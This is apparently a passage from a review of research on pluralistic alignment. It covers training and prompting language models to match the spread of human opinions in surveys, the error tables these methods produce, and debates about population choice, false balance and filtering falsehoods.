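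To test the effect on training, the team had a GPT-4o judge choose the candidate that best expressed a given value, then trained Llama models on those choices using SFT, DPO or GRPO. When the candidates were sampled independently, the trained models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, which is roughly chance, even if the candidates came from 21 different models. When the candidates came from a single request for diverse values, the win rates were about 70% to 90%. The same judge labeled the training data and scored the results, but it did so for every set of candidates, so its biases are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

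The experiment shows that a model can learn a neglected view through preference tuning, but it doesn't show that one model can keep several views, because each of these models learned to favor a single value. The team used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so the share who prefer each response can be estimated directly. These estimates are rough. With ten people, the standard error is about 16 percentage points when the true share is 50%.

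### Training on survey answers

If a survey has already measured the distribution of opinions, a developer can train a model to match it. This is supervised training, like Spectrum Tuning, not preference tuning. Most of these models choose from a fixed list of options, so the tests measure whether a model can predict opinions, not how well it expresses them in conversation.

A survey may include very few people from some groups, such as rural women over 70. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, address this by training a model in two stages. They first train it to reproduce each group's answers. They then pool many pairs of groups that differ in only one characteristic, such as rural or urban residence, to estimate how answers change with that characteristic. In the second stage, they train the model to follow these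 pooled shifts, which mostly adjusts its predictions for the smaller groups.

The method's estimates were closer to the full survey than the small sample it learned from was. It needed 53% to 69% less survey data for similar accuracy. The next table gives the divergence from people's real answers for Qwen3-32B when the questions, the populations or both were new to the model.

| Method | New questions | New populations | Both new |
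|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.342 | 0.317 | 0.281 |
| Training on distributions, first stage only | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.185 |
| Both stages | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.180 |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on distributions. The second stage added least when both the questions and the populations were new. The second stage also assumes that changing one characteristic has the same effect whatever a person's other characteristics are. This assumption could fail if, for example, religion affects the opinions of young and old people differently.

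Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, looked for side effects of training Llama 3.2 1B on US opinion surveys. The training reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. This measure accounts for how far apart the answers are on the survey's scale. Adjusting the temperature alone reduced the distance to 0.17, so a good part of the original error came from overconfidence. But accuracy fell on most of the general-knowledge topics that Jo reports, perhaps because the training disrupted how the model chose between lettered options.

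Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for example, something to read other than books. This training improved general-knowledge scores but damaged creative writing. The model cut off about a third of its stories early and wrote about a girl in a village more often. Its jokes became more varied but usually lacked a punchline. Matching a human distribution on one task can therefore reduce useful diversity on another.

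### Estimating opinions without survey answers

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates opinions at inference time, without training on survey answers. For each question and country, a language model picks relevant characteristics, such as age, gender and religion. The system combines them into groups and uses public statistics to estimate each group's size. It then writes several perspectives for each group, predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective, and averages the results.

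The researchers compared their method with others on 1,191 questions held out of training. The table gives each method's Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the country's name | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on other survey questions | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
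| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Fine-tuning gave the best result for Mistral, but for Qwen2.5 it did worse than simple prompting. Demographic Pluralism was more dependable, although all its distances were above 0.26, the distance between US and Japanese answers in the earlier test.

The variety within groups was important, because a model that gives every young woman in a country the same opinion misses most of the disagreement. In a test with Qwen2.5, the average error for individual groups rose from 0.267 to 0.381 when each group had only one perspective.

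Weighting groups by their share of the population also worked slightly worse than weighting them equally. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were often less accurate for larger groups, so population weights gave the less accurate predictions more influence. Equal weights may help with these errors, but they are a poor way to define representation of a population, because they give a person in a small group more influence than a person in a large one.

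### Whose views should count?

To match a distribution of views, a developer must choose a population. A general chatbot has users in many countries, and Sorensen and colleagues say it is unclear which of them should be the target. The developer could use the whole world, the user's country or a smaller group. A global average would give large countries the most influence, while a national average could still misrepresent groups within the country.

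Wu and Bodhwani show how serious the second problem can be. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another support a policy, and the groups are equally large. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts 50% support overall, but it is badly wrong about both groups. Testing smaller groups would catch this, but surveys often include too few of their members for reliable estimates.

One argument against any system that weights views by how many people hold them is that it ignores how much each person has at stake. In the Pell Grant example, the minority has much more at stake, but a proportional system would mention the grant to only about 20% of users, chosen at random. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could also be dangerous.

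### Is a random opinion any use to the person asking?

The best argument for distributional answers is that they would at least not push everyone in the same direction. If a million people ask about car-free streets and all get the same recommendation, a chatbot could shift public opinion in a way that no single adviser could. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that opinionated advice from language models affects users' judgments.

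But the person asking sees only one answer. Someone who gets the view held by 20% of people may not know that most people disagree, and someone who asks twice may get contradictory advice. Even supporters of distributional pluralism mostly recommend it for other purposes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using it to simulate populations and try out surveys. Halpern and colleagues recommend it especially for creative work, and suggest showing several views together for advice and policy discussion.

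Showing several views can create false balance by giving a fringe position as much space as a widely held one, and a short answer may not have room for them all. Letting users choose a perspective avoids both problems but can reinforce what they already believe. A model asked to speak for a group may also rely on stereotypes.

For most people seeking advice, a better answer would explain the main positions and give the rough share of people who hold each. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar as a remedy for false balance. The user would learn the distribution of views from one answer, and the model would not have to vary its answers at random. The survey-matching methods could supply the percentages, but their errors are still large enough that a real survey is preferable where one exists.

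### Keeping falsehoods and dangerous advice out

People also hold false beliefs, and a model whose answers match a population's will repeat them. Suppose 5% of people would put butter on a serious burn. If a million users ask how to treat one, a perfectly matched model will recommend butter to about 50,000 of them. The model should report the 5% figure when asked what people believe, but it should not recommend butter to 5% of the users who ask for treatment advice.

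Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers. They say an answer can be reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, though they allow extra restrictions for safety. Because popularity alone would let a common misconception through, a developer needs to check facts and safety first, then match the population's spread of views only over the remaining answers.

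This gives the developer considerable power, since an overly strict filter could remove unpopular opinions along with false claims. Many political questions mix facts with values. Someone can oppose compulsory vaccination because they believe a false claim about vaccines or because they value personal choice. A filter that accepts or rejects whole answers might remove both arguments. Checking each factual claim separately, as Tian and colleagues did with biographies, could remove the false claim and keep the argument from personal choice.
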